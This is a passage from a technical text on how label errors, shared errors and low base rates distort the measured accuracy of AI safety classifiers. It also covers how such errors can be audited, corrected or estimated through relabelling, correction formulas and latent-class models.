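If label errors are independent of the classifier's errors, measured sensitivity and the measured false positive rate are both weighted averages of the true sensitivity, S, and the true false positive rate, F (one minus specificity). For example, if 95% of the responses labelled unsafe really are unsafe, measured sensitivity is 95% of S plus 5% of F. Label errors therefore bring the two measured rates closer together, which makes any classifier that beats chance look worse than it is.

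### Why rare unsafe responses make it worse

Now suppose the evaluator draws 100,000 responses from a source in which 1% are unsafe, and hires a better labeller, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The labeller correctly marks 950 of the 1,000 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also marks 990 of the 99,000 safe ones as unsafe. More than half of the "unsafe" labels are wrong, even though the labeller classifies about 99% of all responses correctly.

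Of the 1,940 responses labelled unsafe, 950 are truly unsafe and 990 are safe. The classifier flags 855 of the unsafe ones and about 10 of the safe ones, so its measured sensitivity is 865 / 1,940, or about 45%. An evaluator relying on this figure would conclude that the classifier misses most unsafe responses, when it actually misses one in ten. The measured false-positive rate stays close to the true rate, at 1.05%, because only 50 of the 98,060 responses labelled safe are unsafe.

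If the reference labels are correct, sensitivity shouldn't depend on how common unsafe responses are, because it is calculated only from the unsafe column of the two-by-two table. Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that sensitivity can vary with prevalence when the labels contain errors. Safe responses wrongly labelled unsafe enter the unsafe column, and their number grows with the number of safe responses in the sample.

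The choice of voting rule for a panel therefore depends on the sample. The three-rater panel in the earlier example was 99.2% sensitive and 94.1% specific when one vote was enough for an "unsafe" label, and 89.6% sensitive and 99.9% specific when the label required a majority. The table shows how each rule affects the measured performance of the same classifier, whose true rates are still 90% and 1%.

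| | Any-vote rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity, 50% unsafe | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| Measured false-positive rate, 50% unsafe | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| Measured sensitivity, 1% unsafe | 14.0% | 79.7% |
| Measured false-positive rate, 1% unsafe | 1.0% | 1.1% |

On the sample with 1% unsafe responses, the any-vote rule badly distorts the estimate of sensitivity. On the balanced set, the majority rule gives a reasonable estimate of sensitivity but inflates the measured false-positive rate ninefold, because it labels about 10% of the unsafe responses as safe.

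### The Emory simulation

In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues at Emory University simulated this effect for radiology, where researchers increasingly use language models to extract labels from written reports. They generated 10,000 synthetic cases at prevalences of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, varied the labeller's sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%, and ran 5,000 random trials per condition.

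In their results, a perfect diagnostic model had a measured sensitivity of about 53% at 10% prevalence when label specificity was 90%, even if the labeller found every true case. The formula gives the same result. In 10,000 examples, the labeller marks all 1,000 true cases as positive, along with 900 of the 9,000 others. The model flags only the true cases, so its measured sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,900, or 52.6%. Their abstract gives the label specificity for the 53% figure as 95%, which looks like a slip because the formula gives 1,000 / 1,450, or 69%, at that specificity.

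The effect was much weaker at 30% prevalence, where the perfect model's measured sensitivity never fell below 79.4%. At 90% prevalence the effect reversed because healthy cases were now the rare ones, and a labeller that missed 10% of the true cases cut the model's measured specificity to about 53%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, which also allows for unreliable expert readings of the tests, describes the same pattern, in which the error in measured specificity grows steeply and the error in measured sensitivity shrinks as prevalence rises.

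Chavoshi and colleagues advise maximizing label specificity when the finding is rare, which is also good advice for unsafe outputs. When label specificity fell below 95% at 10% prevalence, every measured sensitivity was below the model's true 95%. An evaluator who knows the labeller's error rates can still calculate the true values, using formulas that Sherwin (2022) derives in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore go too far in calling accurate estimation "fundamentally unattainable" under those conditions.

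### The lowest false-positive rate a test can show

Label errors also limit how low a false-positive rate an evaluator can demonstrate. A perfect classifier flags every unsafe response, and those mislabelled as safe count as false alarms. On the balanced set with 95% sensitive and 95% specific labels, a perfect classifier has a measured false-positive rate of 5% and therefore a measured specificity of 95%. More generally, if errors are independent, the measured false-positive rate is on average at least the share of "safe" labels that are wrong, multiplied by the classifier's sensitivity.

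This limit matters because operators want very low false-positive rates. The complete system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. Suppose an evaluator wants to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.05% for a classifier with 90% sensitivity. If one in 1,000 of the responses labelled safe is actually unsafe, the measured rate will be about 0.14%, nearly three times the true one. To keep the measured rate within 10% of the true one, the evaluator would need fewer than one such error in every 18,000 "safe" labels. A panel of clinicians is unlikely to label a balanced set of difficult responses that accurately.

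Even a modest claim, such as a measured false-positive rate of 1%, can depend on a few labels. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 10 of 1,000 responses labelled safe. If five of the 1,000 are really unsafe, then 4 or 5 of the 10 flags are probably correct, and the true false-positive rate is about 0.55%.

Testing on ordinary traffic makes the problem much smaller, because there are few unsafe responses to mislabel. If 1 response in 1,000 is unsafe and the labeller misses 5% of those, only about 0.005% of the "safe" labels are wrong. So it makes sense to measure the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and sensitivity on a set with many more unsafe responses, as long as these resemble the unsafe responses in the traffic.

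### When the classifier and the labeller make the same mistakes

So far the classifier and the labeller have erred independently. At the opposite extreme, suppose the classifier copies the labeller's decision on every response. On the balanced set with 95% sensitive and 95% specific labels, its measured sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%, although the true values would both be 95%.

Most real cases lie in between. The table shows how much the example classifier's measured rates can change depending only on how often its errors coincide with the labeller's. Its true rates are 90% and 1% throughout.

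| | Balanced set: sensitivity | Balanced set: false-positive rate | 1% unsafe: sensitivity | 1% unsafe: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors never coincide | 85.0% | 6.0% | 43.8% | 1.06% |
| Errors are independent | 85.6% | 5.45% | 44.6% | 1.05% |
| Errors coincide as often as possible | 91.0% | 0% | 97.4% | 0% |

Independent errors are almost the worst case for the classifier's measured performance, because an accurate classifier and an accurate labeller rarely make the same mistake by chance. Any tendency to err on the same responses raises measured performance, possibly above the true value. On the sample with 1% unsafe responses, the same classifier could have a measured sensitivity anywhere between 44% and 97%.

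Chavoshi and colleagues calculated similar limits. For a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity at 10% prevalence, the best and worst measured sensitivities were as much as 37 percentage points apart. (One of their illustrations understates the range. For a model with a true sensitivity of 80%, they give a worst case of 61.8% and a best case of 81.6%. The best case seems to divide by the 3,800 cases that the model called positive; dividing by the 3,400 that the labeller called positive, as their definition requires, gives 91.2%.)

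Shared errors can also arise because some cases are easier than others. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test detects only half of diseased patients but never gives a false positive. If a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% errs independently of the reference test, its measured sensitivity is also 80%, because the patients the reference test detects are representative of all diseased patients. But if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 in diseased patients, measured sensitivity rises to 96%. Similarly, if a panel and a classifier both recognized blatant encouragement of self-harm but missed subtler forms, measured sensitivity would be inflated because it would be based mostly on the blatant cases.

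### Where shared errors come from

One common reason a classifier shares errors with its test labels is that the same annotators labeled its training data. If they mark every frank discussion of drug doses as unsafe, the classifier will learn to flag such discussions, and the evaluator will count those flags as correct. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) compared human and model ratings of the quality of classroom teaching. One family of models achieved "super-human" results on standard metrics, but methods that allowed for unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations and racial biases across both the models and the human raters.

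Labels from a language model carry the same risk when the classifier comes from the same model family or learned from that model's output. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, show how hard these shared errors are to spot, though in a non-safety task: training a small model to sort messages, such as support requests, into categories. A language model wrote each message to fit an intended answer, and they kept the message only if a second pass, without access to that answer, chose the same one. They note that this screening can't remove an error that both passes make.

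They then had a model from another family label the held-out messages, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the existing labels. The classifier, trained on data from the same generator, disagreed with 39.9% of these disputed labels and 12.2% of the others, so its apparent errors are more common where the labels are doubtful. But if all the disputed labels were wrong and the classifier erred independently, it should have disagreed with nearly all of them. Either many of the disputed labels were right or the classifier had learned some of the generator's mistakes, and we can't tell which from these figures.

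The disputes also clustered on particular answers. In 16 of the 33 disagreements over multiple-choice questions, the outside model chose the option that trained classifiers were most likely to confuse with the labelled one. Errors in safety labels probably also concentrate on borderline responses, where classifiers make most of their mistakes.

### Why the direction of the bias is unknown

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that an imperfect reference can make sensitivity and specificity look either too high or too low, depending on whether the test and the reference err on the same patients. The two-by-two table alone can't show which has happened, because it provides only three independent numbers for a given number of responses. The evaluator has seven unknowns: the base rate, two error rates for the classifier, two for the labeller, and how often their errors coincide on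 unsafe responses and on safe ones. The evaluator therefore needs further data, such as a second, more careful labelling of a sample.

Occasionally a classifier's measured results are too good for its errors to be independent of the labeller's. Suppose the labels on a balanced set are 95% sensitive and 95% specific. If the errors were independent, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would have a measured false-positive rate of at least 4.5%. If the evaluator measures 1% on a large set, the classifier probably shares many of the labeller's errors.

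Foody warns that even a classifier no better than a coin toss can have a relatively high Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary measure that uses all four cells of the two-by-two table. Independent label errors couldn't cause this, because the classifier's outputs would then be unrelated to the labels.

### Surface cues in a situational-safety benchmark

A classifier can also match the labels by using cues unrelated to danger. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, looked for such cues in six benchmarks of situational safety. These test whether a model that reads images and text can tell when the pictured situation makes an ordinary request dangerous. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, which is harmless if the user is above a rail yard but dangerous if the user is in the middle of the track.

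One of the benchmarks, the chat part of MSSBench, has 1,200 cases in 600 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe scene. Barrios and Barrios matched 82.3% of its labels without looking at the pictures, by calling an image unsafe if its longest side was over 640 pixels. The rule works because the benchmark's creators took the safe photographs from an existing collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where the images happened to be larger. Of the seven commercial models Barrios and Barrios tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the rule, at 88.4%.

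An image's size doesn't make its label wrong, and the models don't appear to have relied on size much. When Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same dimensions and retested the two open models with the highest AUROC, the AUROC fell only from 0.859 to 0.846 for one and from 0.860 to 0.853 for the other. Of the five commercial models with case-by-case results, none did clearly worse on the 212 cases where the size rule fails. The 82.3% mainly means that a score near 80% on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model can recognize danger.

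The cue may still affect which model looks best. Barrios and Barrios selected 88 pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance and re-ranked 14 open models on them. The new ranking correlated at 0.71 with the original, and one model moved from 13th place to 5th. Some of this movement is probably chance, since 88 pairs is a small sample.

The researchers checked very few of the labels. One annotator, who didn't know the labels, looked at 20 situations from the "offensive" category that the benchmark labels unsafe, and saw danger in only four. The researchers acknowledge that this check is too small to estimate the label error rate. The annotator may also have been looking for physical danger in situations that the benchmark's creators considered unsafe because they were offensive.

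### What label errors do to comparisons

An evaluator who only wants to choose the better of two classifiers might hope that label errors affect both equally. This is roughly true of accuracy when the errors are random. Suppose the labeller swaps a share ε of the labels at random, at the same rate for safe and unsafe responses and regardless of how the classifiers score them. A classifier with true accuracy A then has:

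measured accuracy = (1 − ε)·A + ε·(1 − A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·A

When a fraction ε of labels is swapped, the measured difference in accuracy between two classifiers is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 10% of labels are swapped, classifiers with true accuracies of 94% and 90% have measured accuracies of 85.2% and 82.0%, so a gap of 4 points becomes 3.2. The better classifier still scores higher on average, but the evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many test items to detect the difference as reliably.

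Barrios and Barrios apply the same factor to a different gap. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of pairs but labelled only 69.8% of scenes correctly, a gap of 18.2 points. If the benchmark had swapped the labels in a random 10% of pairs, the true gap would be about 18.2 / 0.8, or 22.8 points. Random swaps can only make the gap look smaller, so they can't explain it.

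Label errors related to the scores could instead enlarge the gap. Part of the gap comes from models being better at comparing two scenes from the same situation than two unrelated scenes. Reversing the labels of only 9 to 11 of the 600 pairs, chosen to shrink this part the most, would make it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Even random label errors can reverse a ranking by false-positive rate, so the result for accuracy doesn't carry over. Compare the example classifier, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, with a weaker one that has 60% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. On the balanced set with 95% sensitive and 95% specific labels, their measured false-positive rates are 5.45% and 4.9%. The weaker classifier seems to raise fewer false alarms, although it raises twice as many. The stronger one looks worse because it catches more of the unsafe responses that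 the labeller marked as safe, and these count as false positives.

Errors that a classifier shares with the labeller can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that is 96% accurate and errs independently of the labeller has a measured accuracy of 91.4%. A classifier that is only 93% accurate, but repeats half of the labeller's mistakes, has a measured accuracy of 93.0% and ranks higher. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) warns that an imperfect reference can bias all the usual measures for comparing two tests, including differences and ratios of their sensitivities. A guard model trained on one language model's labels therefore has an unfair advantage in any ranking that uses labels from the same model.

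## Finding label errors and correcting for them

An evaluator who suspects errors in the reference labels can audit them by having some responses relabelled more carefully. The evaluator can then use the new labels to replace wrong ones, or to estimate how often the original labeller errs and correct the measured rates mathematically. Either way, the evaluator has to decide which responses to relabel, how many, who will relabel them, and what the relabellers may be told.

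### Who relabels and what they know

The new labels must be more accurate than the old ones, or the audit will only replace one set of errors with another. This usually requires a larger panel, more specialized raters or more time per response. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) identifies scarce expert attention as a binding constraint on keeping a medical benchmark accurate.

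Language models are cheaper auditors, but they differ widely in how readily they flag a label as wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of response pairs in which people marked the better response. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 191 labels as wrong. After Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 checked the same pairs, 118 labels had been flagged by at least two of the three models, and only 38 by all three.

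Auditors should not see the original label, because they may accept one they would not have chosen. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two computer science students each checked 128 items from a safety dataset. One disagreed with none of the existing labels and the other disagreed with one. The students also checked whether each item's written explanation matched its label, so they probably saw the labels. Even if they had not, their results would be compatible with an error rate of 3% or 4%, far above the one error in 18,000 "safe" labels that an evaluator would need to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

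As with the original panel, the evaluator should also hide the classifier's score and the reason each response is on the list. If the list contains only responses where the classifier and the label disagree, anyone who knows this and can guess the classifier's answer can work out the label. Adding responses where they agree prevents this.

### Choosing which responses to relabel

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the label error rate, but it finds few errors for the work involved. In the balanced set of 2,000 responses with 5% of the labels wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain about 10 of the 100 errors. The classifier and the labels disagree on about 199 responses, and if their errors are independent, relabelling those responses would uncover about 95 of the errors.

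Evaluators can also use a model's predicted probabilities to rank labels by how suspicious they look. One way to do this is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2021 and used to find errors in standard machine-learning test sets. The evaluator splits the labelled data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to score each item in the remaining part by the probability that it is unsafe. The evaluator repeats this until every item has a score from a model that did not train on it. Suppose the items labelled unsafe have an average score of 0.80. An item labelled safe is then suspect if it scores 0.80 or more. An item labelled unsafe is suspect if the model gives "safe" at least as much probability as it gives, on average, to items labelled safe. Each label has its own cut-off because the model may generally be more confident about one label than the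 other.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for label errors in seven benchmarks, some of which include safety questions. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker models do, and a wrong label less often. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted one curve on which the strongest models always match the label and another on which they never do, then ranked items by how much better the second curve fitted. This flagged 874 of 19,164 items, and 81% of those were mislabelled or too subjective to have one right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label is much simpler and did nearly as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 items mislabelled, compared with 95% for the curve-based ranking.

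But the 3% of unflagged items with bad labels comes to roughly 550, compared with about 700 among the flagged items, so the method missed about two in five bad labels. The count also depends on GPT-5.4, which was used to combine the judgements of several strong models and determine which labels were wrong. If strong models made the same error as the label, neither the ranking nor the check would catch it. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel also removed 1,685 items, many of them safety questions, on which all the generative models gave the same answer.

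A list of suspect labels can also help identify models that may have been fitted too closely to a benchmark. One reward model (a model trained to score responses) matched 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that it had trained on overlapping data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

### The HaloGuard adjudication

*HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed only cases where the classifier disagreed with the benchmark label. It judged 1,420 of these failures, from two rounds of testing on English benchmarks, against HaloGuard's own written policy.

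| Verdict | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark label wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| Classifier wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
| Unresolved | 41 | 2.9% |

Label errors were judged to explain 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms, which implies about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

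The fall in the false-positive rate is hard to reproduce from the counts. The developers confirmed nearly all the false alarms, so they attribute the fall to relabelled misses, which add to the pool of safe prompts. To explain the fall, that pool would have to grow by about 30%. But 490 false alarms at a rate of 4.3% imply at least 11,000 safe prompts, so adding some 716 relabelled misses would enlarge the pool by only about 6%. The published rates may be averages over benchmarks of very different sizes, in which case they can't be calculated from these counts alone.

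### Wrong labels and different policies

The developers accepted 97% of the false alarms as their classifier's errors, so they did not always rule in its favour. They suggest that benchmark annotators were cautious and marked borderline prompts as harmful. However, the same pattern would appear if the annotators made no mistakes and HaloGuard's policy permitted more than theirs. Any prompt that the benchmark forbids and HaloGuard permits would count as a miss at first and as a mislabel after the review. A false alarm on a prompt that both policies permit would remain a false alarm.

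The published examples fit either explanation. They include a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and a request for a joke about men, both of which the benchmarks labelled harmful. Under HaloGuard's policy, a request is harmful if the user wants help with something dangerous or forbidden, and neither request qualifies. The developers left a benchmark of toxic language out of their tests because, they said, an insult aimed at the model isn't a harmful request. But they kept ToxicChat, which also covers toxic conversation. If ToxicChat's annotators marked such an insult as harmful, they may have applied their own policy correctly.

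A label is wrong only if it misapplies the policy the annotator was working under. To separate errors from policy differences, a reviewer can judge each disputed item twice, once under the benchmark's policy and once under the operator's. If the label is wrong under the benchmark's policy, the evaluator can correct it for everyone who uses the benchmark. If it is right under that policy but wrong under the operator's, the evaluator should count it separately as a policy difference.

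Relabelling a test set to the classifier's own policy changes what the test measures, from how well the classifier detects what the benchmark forbids to how well it follows its own rules. An operator who has adopted those rules may care more about the second measure, but the resulting score can't be compared with other classifiers' scores on the original labels. HaloGuard's smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9 on the original labels and 95.3 after correction, while its best competitor has 87.0 on the original labels and no corrected score. The evaluator would also have to relabel the whole test set, because some prompts that both the benchmark and the classifier label safe may break the classifier's policy.

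*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether a response breaks a written policy, and it presents label errors in the opposite direction. In one example, the benchmark labels as safe a response that explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. CourtGuard's policy forbids presenting false information as fact, especially where it could harm the public. Here too, the annotators may have made a mistake or applied a narrower policy.

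Reviewing only the apparent misses or only the apparent false alarms can find label errors in only one direction, and it fully corrects only one of the two rates. On the balanced set with independent errors, measured sensitivity is 85.6% and the measured false-positive rate is 5.45% before any review. Reviewing only the apparent misses raises sensitivity to its true value of 90% but lowers the false-positive rate only to 5.2%. Reviewing only the apparent false alarms lowers the false-positive rate to its true value of 1% but raises sensitivity only to 86.2%.

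### Errors hidden among the agreements

Reviewing both kinds of disagreement, as the HaloGuard developers did, still leaves out every response on which the classifier and the label agree. The table shows two versions of the balanced set. In both, the labeller is 95% sensitive and 95% specific, and the classifier actually flags 90% of unsafe responses and 1% of safe ones. In the second version, the 100 unsafe responses that the classifier misses include all 50 that the labeller missed.

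| | Independent errors | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled unsafe | 855.5 | 900.5 |
| Flagged, labelled safe | 54.5 | 9.5 |
| Not flagged, labelled unsafe | 144.5 | 99.5 |
| Not flagged, labelled safe | 945.5 | 990.5 |
| Truly unsafe responses in the row above | 5 | 50 |
| Measured sensitivity before the review | 85.6% | 90.1% |
| Measured sensitivity after reviewing disagreements | 90.5% | 94.7% |

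The review works well if the errors are independent, but with shared misses it replaces an almost exact estimate with one nearly five points too high. This happens because the review removes the safe responses that the labeller wrongly called unsafe, which had made the classifier look worse, but leaves the 50 shared misses, which make it look better.

The revised labels also favour this classifier over others. Suppose a second classifier has the same true rates but catches 45 of the 50 shared misses. Those 45 count as false positives on the revised labels, so its measured false-positive rate is 5.2%, compared with 0.9% for the first.

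In medical testing this practice is called discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration advised against it in 2007, in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. In its worked example, a new test detects 44 of 51 true cases, a sensitivity of 86.3%. Compared with an older, imperfect test, it appears to detect 40 of 44, or 90.9%. Retesting the nine patients on whom the two tests disagree and correcting the table raises the estimate to 45 of 46, or 97.8%. The correction moves the estimate further from the truth because both tests missed the same six cases, and nobody retested those patients.

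Such a review can only raise measured agreement, however bad the reviewer is. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would improve it. Tossing a coin for each of the 199 disagreements in the independent case would raise the classifier's measured accuracy from 90% to 95%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports what further tests found about the disputed specimens but calculates performance from the original results, which is better practice.

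The HaloGuard developers call their corrected figures conservative because they still counted unreviewed and unresolved failures as failures. But the true miss rate could be higher if some labels are wrong on unreviewed prompts where the classifier agreed with the label. Suppose a set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts by the corrected labels, and the classifier misses 3.1% of the harmful ones. If 1% of the prompts both labeled and classified as safe are really harmful, the miss rate is 4.0%. If about 7% are, it returns to the original 9.5%. Only a small share of false alarms were attributed to label errors, which suggests that few "safe" labels are wrong among the prompts the classifier flagged, but this is little evidence about harms that both the annotators and the classifier missed.

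Developers also clean training data this way. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a language model relabel 1.9 million training items for the guard model of the same name. They kept every item whose new label matched the old one and ran the model three more times on the rest. Experts then reviewed the label changes on which all three runs agreed. This method removes many errors with relatively little work, but any error that the language model shared with the original annotators stays in the training data.

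### Adding a sample of agreements

The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well, and to weight each sampled response by the number of responses it represents. The next table shows this method for the set with shared misses, in round numbers. The auditors relabel all the disagreements, a random tenth of the responses that are flagged and labelled unsafe, and a random fifth of those that are unflagged and labelled safe.

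| | Responses | Relabelled | Found unsafe | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled unsafe | 900 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Flagged, labelled safe | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not flagged, labelled unsafe | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Not flagged, labelled safe | 990 | 198 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

Each group's weight is the number of responses in the group divided by the number relabelled. The last column adds up to 1,000 unsafe responses, of which the classifier flagged 900, so sensitivity is 90%. The other 1,000 responses are safe and the classifier flagged 10 of them, so the false-positive rate is 1%. The calculation needs only correct new labels and a random sample within each group, so the classifier and the original labeller don't have to err independently.

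The weights are essential if the audit deliberately oversamples some groups. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) warns against using the proportions of labels in its sample to estimate how often attacks succeed, because the 240 responses to attempted jailbreaks included extra cases on which automatic judges disagreed. Two raters labelled the responses, and only 132 had a clear final label, so choosing disputed cases also produced many ambiguous ones.

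Most of the uncertainty comes from the last row. With 10 unsafe responses found among 198, the true share could be anywhere from 2.8% to 9.0%, or about 27 to 90 of all 990. Sensitivity could then be anywhere from 87% to 92%, before allowing for chance in the selection of the test set. Additional effort on this group would do the most to narrow the range. On ordinary traffic the group is far larger, and each unsafe response found in the sample stands for many more.

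Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out standard errors for this design. In their invented example, a test's sensitivity is 90% when measured against an imperfect reference. Applying a more careful test to 200 specimens from each of the four groups corrects the estimate to 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. This takes 800 careful tests, compared with about 1,450 for the same precision from an ordinary sample.

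### Correcting for known error rates

Sometimes the evaluator can't relabel the test set but knows from another audit how often the labeller errs. If those errors are independent of the classifier's, the evaluator can run the distortion formulas backwards. Let n be the number of flagged responses, x the number of these labelled unsafe, and U the unknown number that are truly unsafe. With a and b again standing for the labeller's sensitivity and specificity:

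x = a·U + (1 − b)·(n − U)

Solving for U gives:

U = [x − (1 − b)·n] / (a + b − 1)

In the independent case on the balanced set, the classifier flags 910 responses, of which 855.5 are labelled unsafe. Since a and b are both 0.95, U is (855.5 − 45.5) / 0.9, or 900. Applying the same formula to the 1,090 unflagged responses, of which 144.5 are labelled unsafe, gives 100. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 900 / 1,000 and the corrected false-positive rate is 10 / 1,000, which match the true values.

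The formula fails when misses are shared. It estimates that 950 of the 910 flagged responses are unsafe, which gives a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of −4%. An evaluator can tell from these impossible results that an assumption is wrong, but a smaller overlap in errors can give a plausible wrong answer. Hawkins and colleagues consider the assumption that errors are independent highly questionable in most cases.

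The correction also depends on how precisely the evaluator knows the labeller's error rates. Corrected sensitivity depends only on the labeller's specificity, because the factor a + b − 1 cancels when the number of unsafe responses flagged is divided by the total number of unsafe responses. Suppose an audit of 200 safe responses finds that the labeller wrongly marked 10 as unsafe. The labeller's specificity could then be between about 91% and 97%, which would put the classifier's corrected sensitivity on the balanced set between 88% and 94%.

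The range is much wider when unsafe responses are rare. In the earlier sample of 100,000 responses, 1% of them unsafe, the classifier's measured sensitivity is about 45%, and the corrected value is 90% if the labeller's specificity is 99%. If the specificity is 99.2%, the corrected value falls to 74.5%, and if it is 98.9%, the corrected value is slightly over 100%. An audit that finds 10 errors in 1,000 safe responses is compatible with all three, since it only places the specificity between 98.2% and 99.5%. The corrected sensitivity could be anywhere from about 61% to 100%. The uncorrected figure has a much narrower interval, from about 42% to 47%, but the true value lies far outside it.

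An evaluator can use simulation to combine uncertainty about the labeller's specificity with chance variation in the test results. Each run draws a plausible specificity and plausible test counts, then calculates the corrected sensitivity. The middle 95% of several thousand results gives an approximate interval. The method still relies on the labeller erring as often on the test set as in the audit, which is doubtful if the audit used easier responses.

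### Estimating without any trusted labels

When the labellers' error rates are unknown, an evaluator can try to infer them from how often several labellers agree. Latent-class models do this by treating the true label as an unobserved variable. The basic ones, including the Dawid–Skene procedure, assume that labellers make errors independently. Under that assumption, labellers agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the truth, so how much they agree shows how accurate they are.

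Two labellers are not enough. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model labelled the same 400 responses. Both called 36 unsafe and 325 safe, Llama Guard alone called 26 unsafe, and the DeepSeek judge alone called 13 unsafe. A two-by-two table provides only three independent numbers, and even without shared errors there are five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates per labeller). Many different answers fit exactly, including these two:

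| | No false alarms | No misses |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe responses | 84 (21.1%) | 35 (8.7%) |
| Llama Guard | catches 73.5% of unsafe responses | clears 92.6% of safe responses |
| DeepSeek judge | catches 58.1% of unsafe responses | clears 96.2% of safe responses |

With a third labeller there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, so the model can usually be solved. Two labellers can also suffice if they label two collections with different base rates and have the same error rates on both. Equal error rates are hard to guarantee, because a collection with more unsafe responses may also contain more obvious ones.

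When labellers make the same mistakes, these models can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose the evaluator uses two expert labellers, each 95% sensitive and specific, with the classifier as the third, and the experts make exactly the same mistakes. The model can fit the data perfectly with both experts' error rates set to zero. Its estimate of the classifier's sensitivity is then 85.6%, the same as if the evaluator had treated the experts' labels as correct. More elaborate models allow for shared errors, but they add unknowns and so need more data or further assumptions. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates, and recommends reporting results from several models.

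A few trusted labels can rule out explanations that the models can't. In the table of 400 responses, the two labellers disagree on 39. All 39 are unsafe if neither labeller raises false alarms, and all are safe if neither misses an unsafe response. An expert who read those 39 could therefore rule out at least one of these explanations.

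## What a flag is worth when unsafe outputs are rare

Suppose an audit confirms that the example classifier flags 90% of unsafe responses and 1% of safe ones. On the balanced test set, 98.9% of its flags are correct. The operator's traffic is 1,000,000 responses a day, of which 1,000 are unsafe. The classifier flags 900 of the unsafe responses and 9,990 of the safe ones (1% of 999,000). That makes 10,890 flags a day, of which 8.3% are correct.

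The classifier has the same error rates on the traffic as it had in the test. But the test set had one safe response for every unsafe one, and the traffic has 999, so the ratio of false alarms to correct flags is 999 times as high. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy.

### From error rates to predictive values

Let p, S and F again stand for the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate. A share p·S of all responses is unsafe and flagged, and a share (1 − p)·F is safe and flagged, so:

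positive predictive value = p·S / [p·S + (1 − p)·F]

The same reasoning for unflagged responses gives:

negative predictive value = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − S)]

The first formula is easier to use when written in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged response is unsafe are p/(1 − p) × S/F. For the example classifier, S/F is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. On the balanced set, the odds rise from 1:1 to 90:1. On the operator's traffic, they rise from 1:999 to 90:999, or about 1:11.

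| Base rate | Flags per million responses | Precision | Negative predictive value | Share safe before any screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 455,000 | 98.9% | 90.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 90.9% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 18,900 | 47.6% | 99.90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 99.990% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 99.999% | 99.99% |

In the last two rows almost all the flags are false alarms, so the number of flags barely falls when unsafe responses become ten times rarer. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) derive the same formula for events such as cardiac arrests in hospital. They point out that precision approaches zero along with the base rate unless the false-positive rate is extremely small. They also warn that staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore real alarms.

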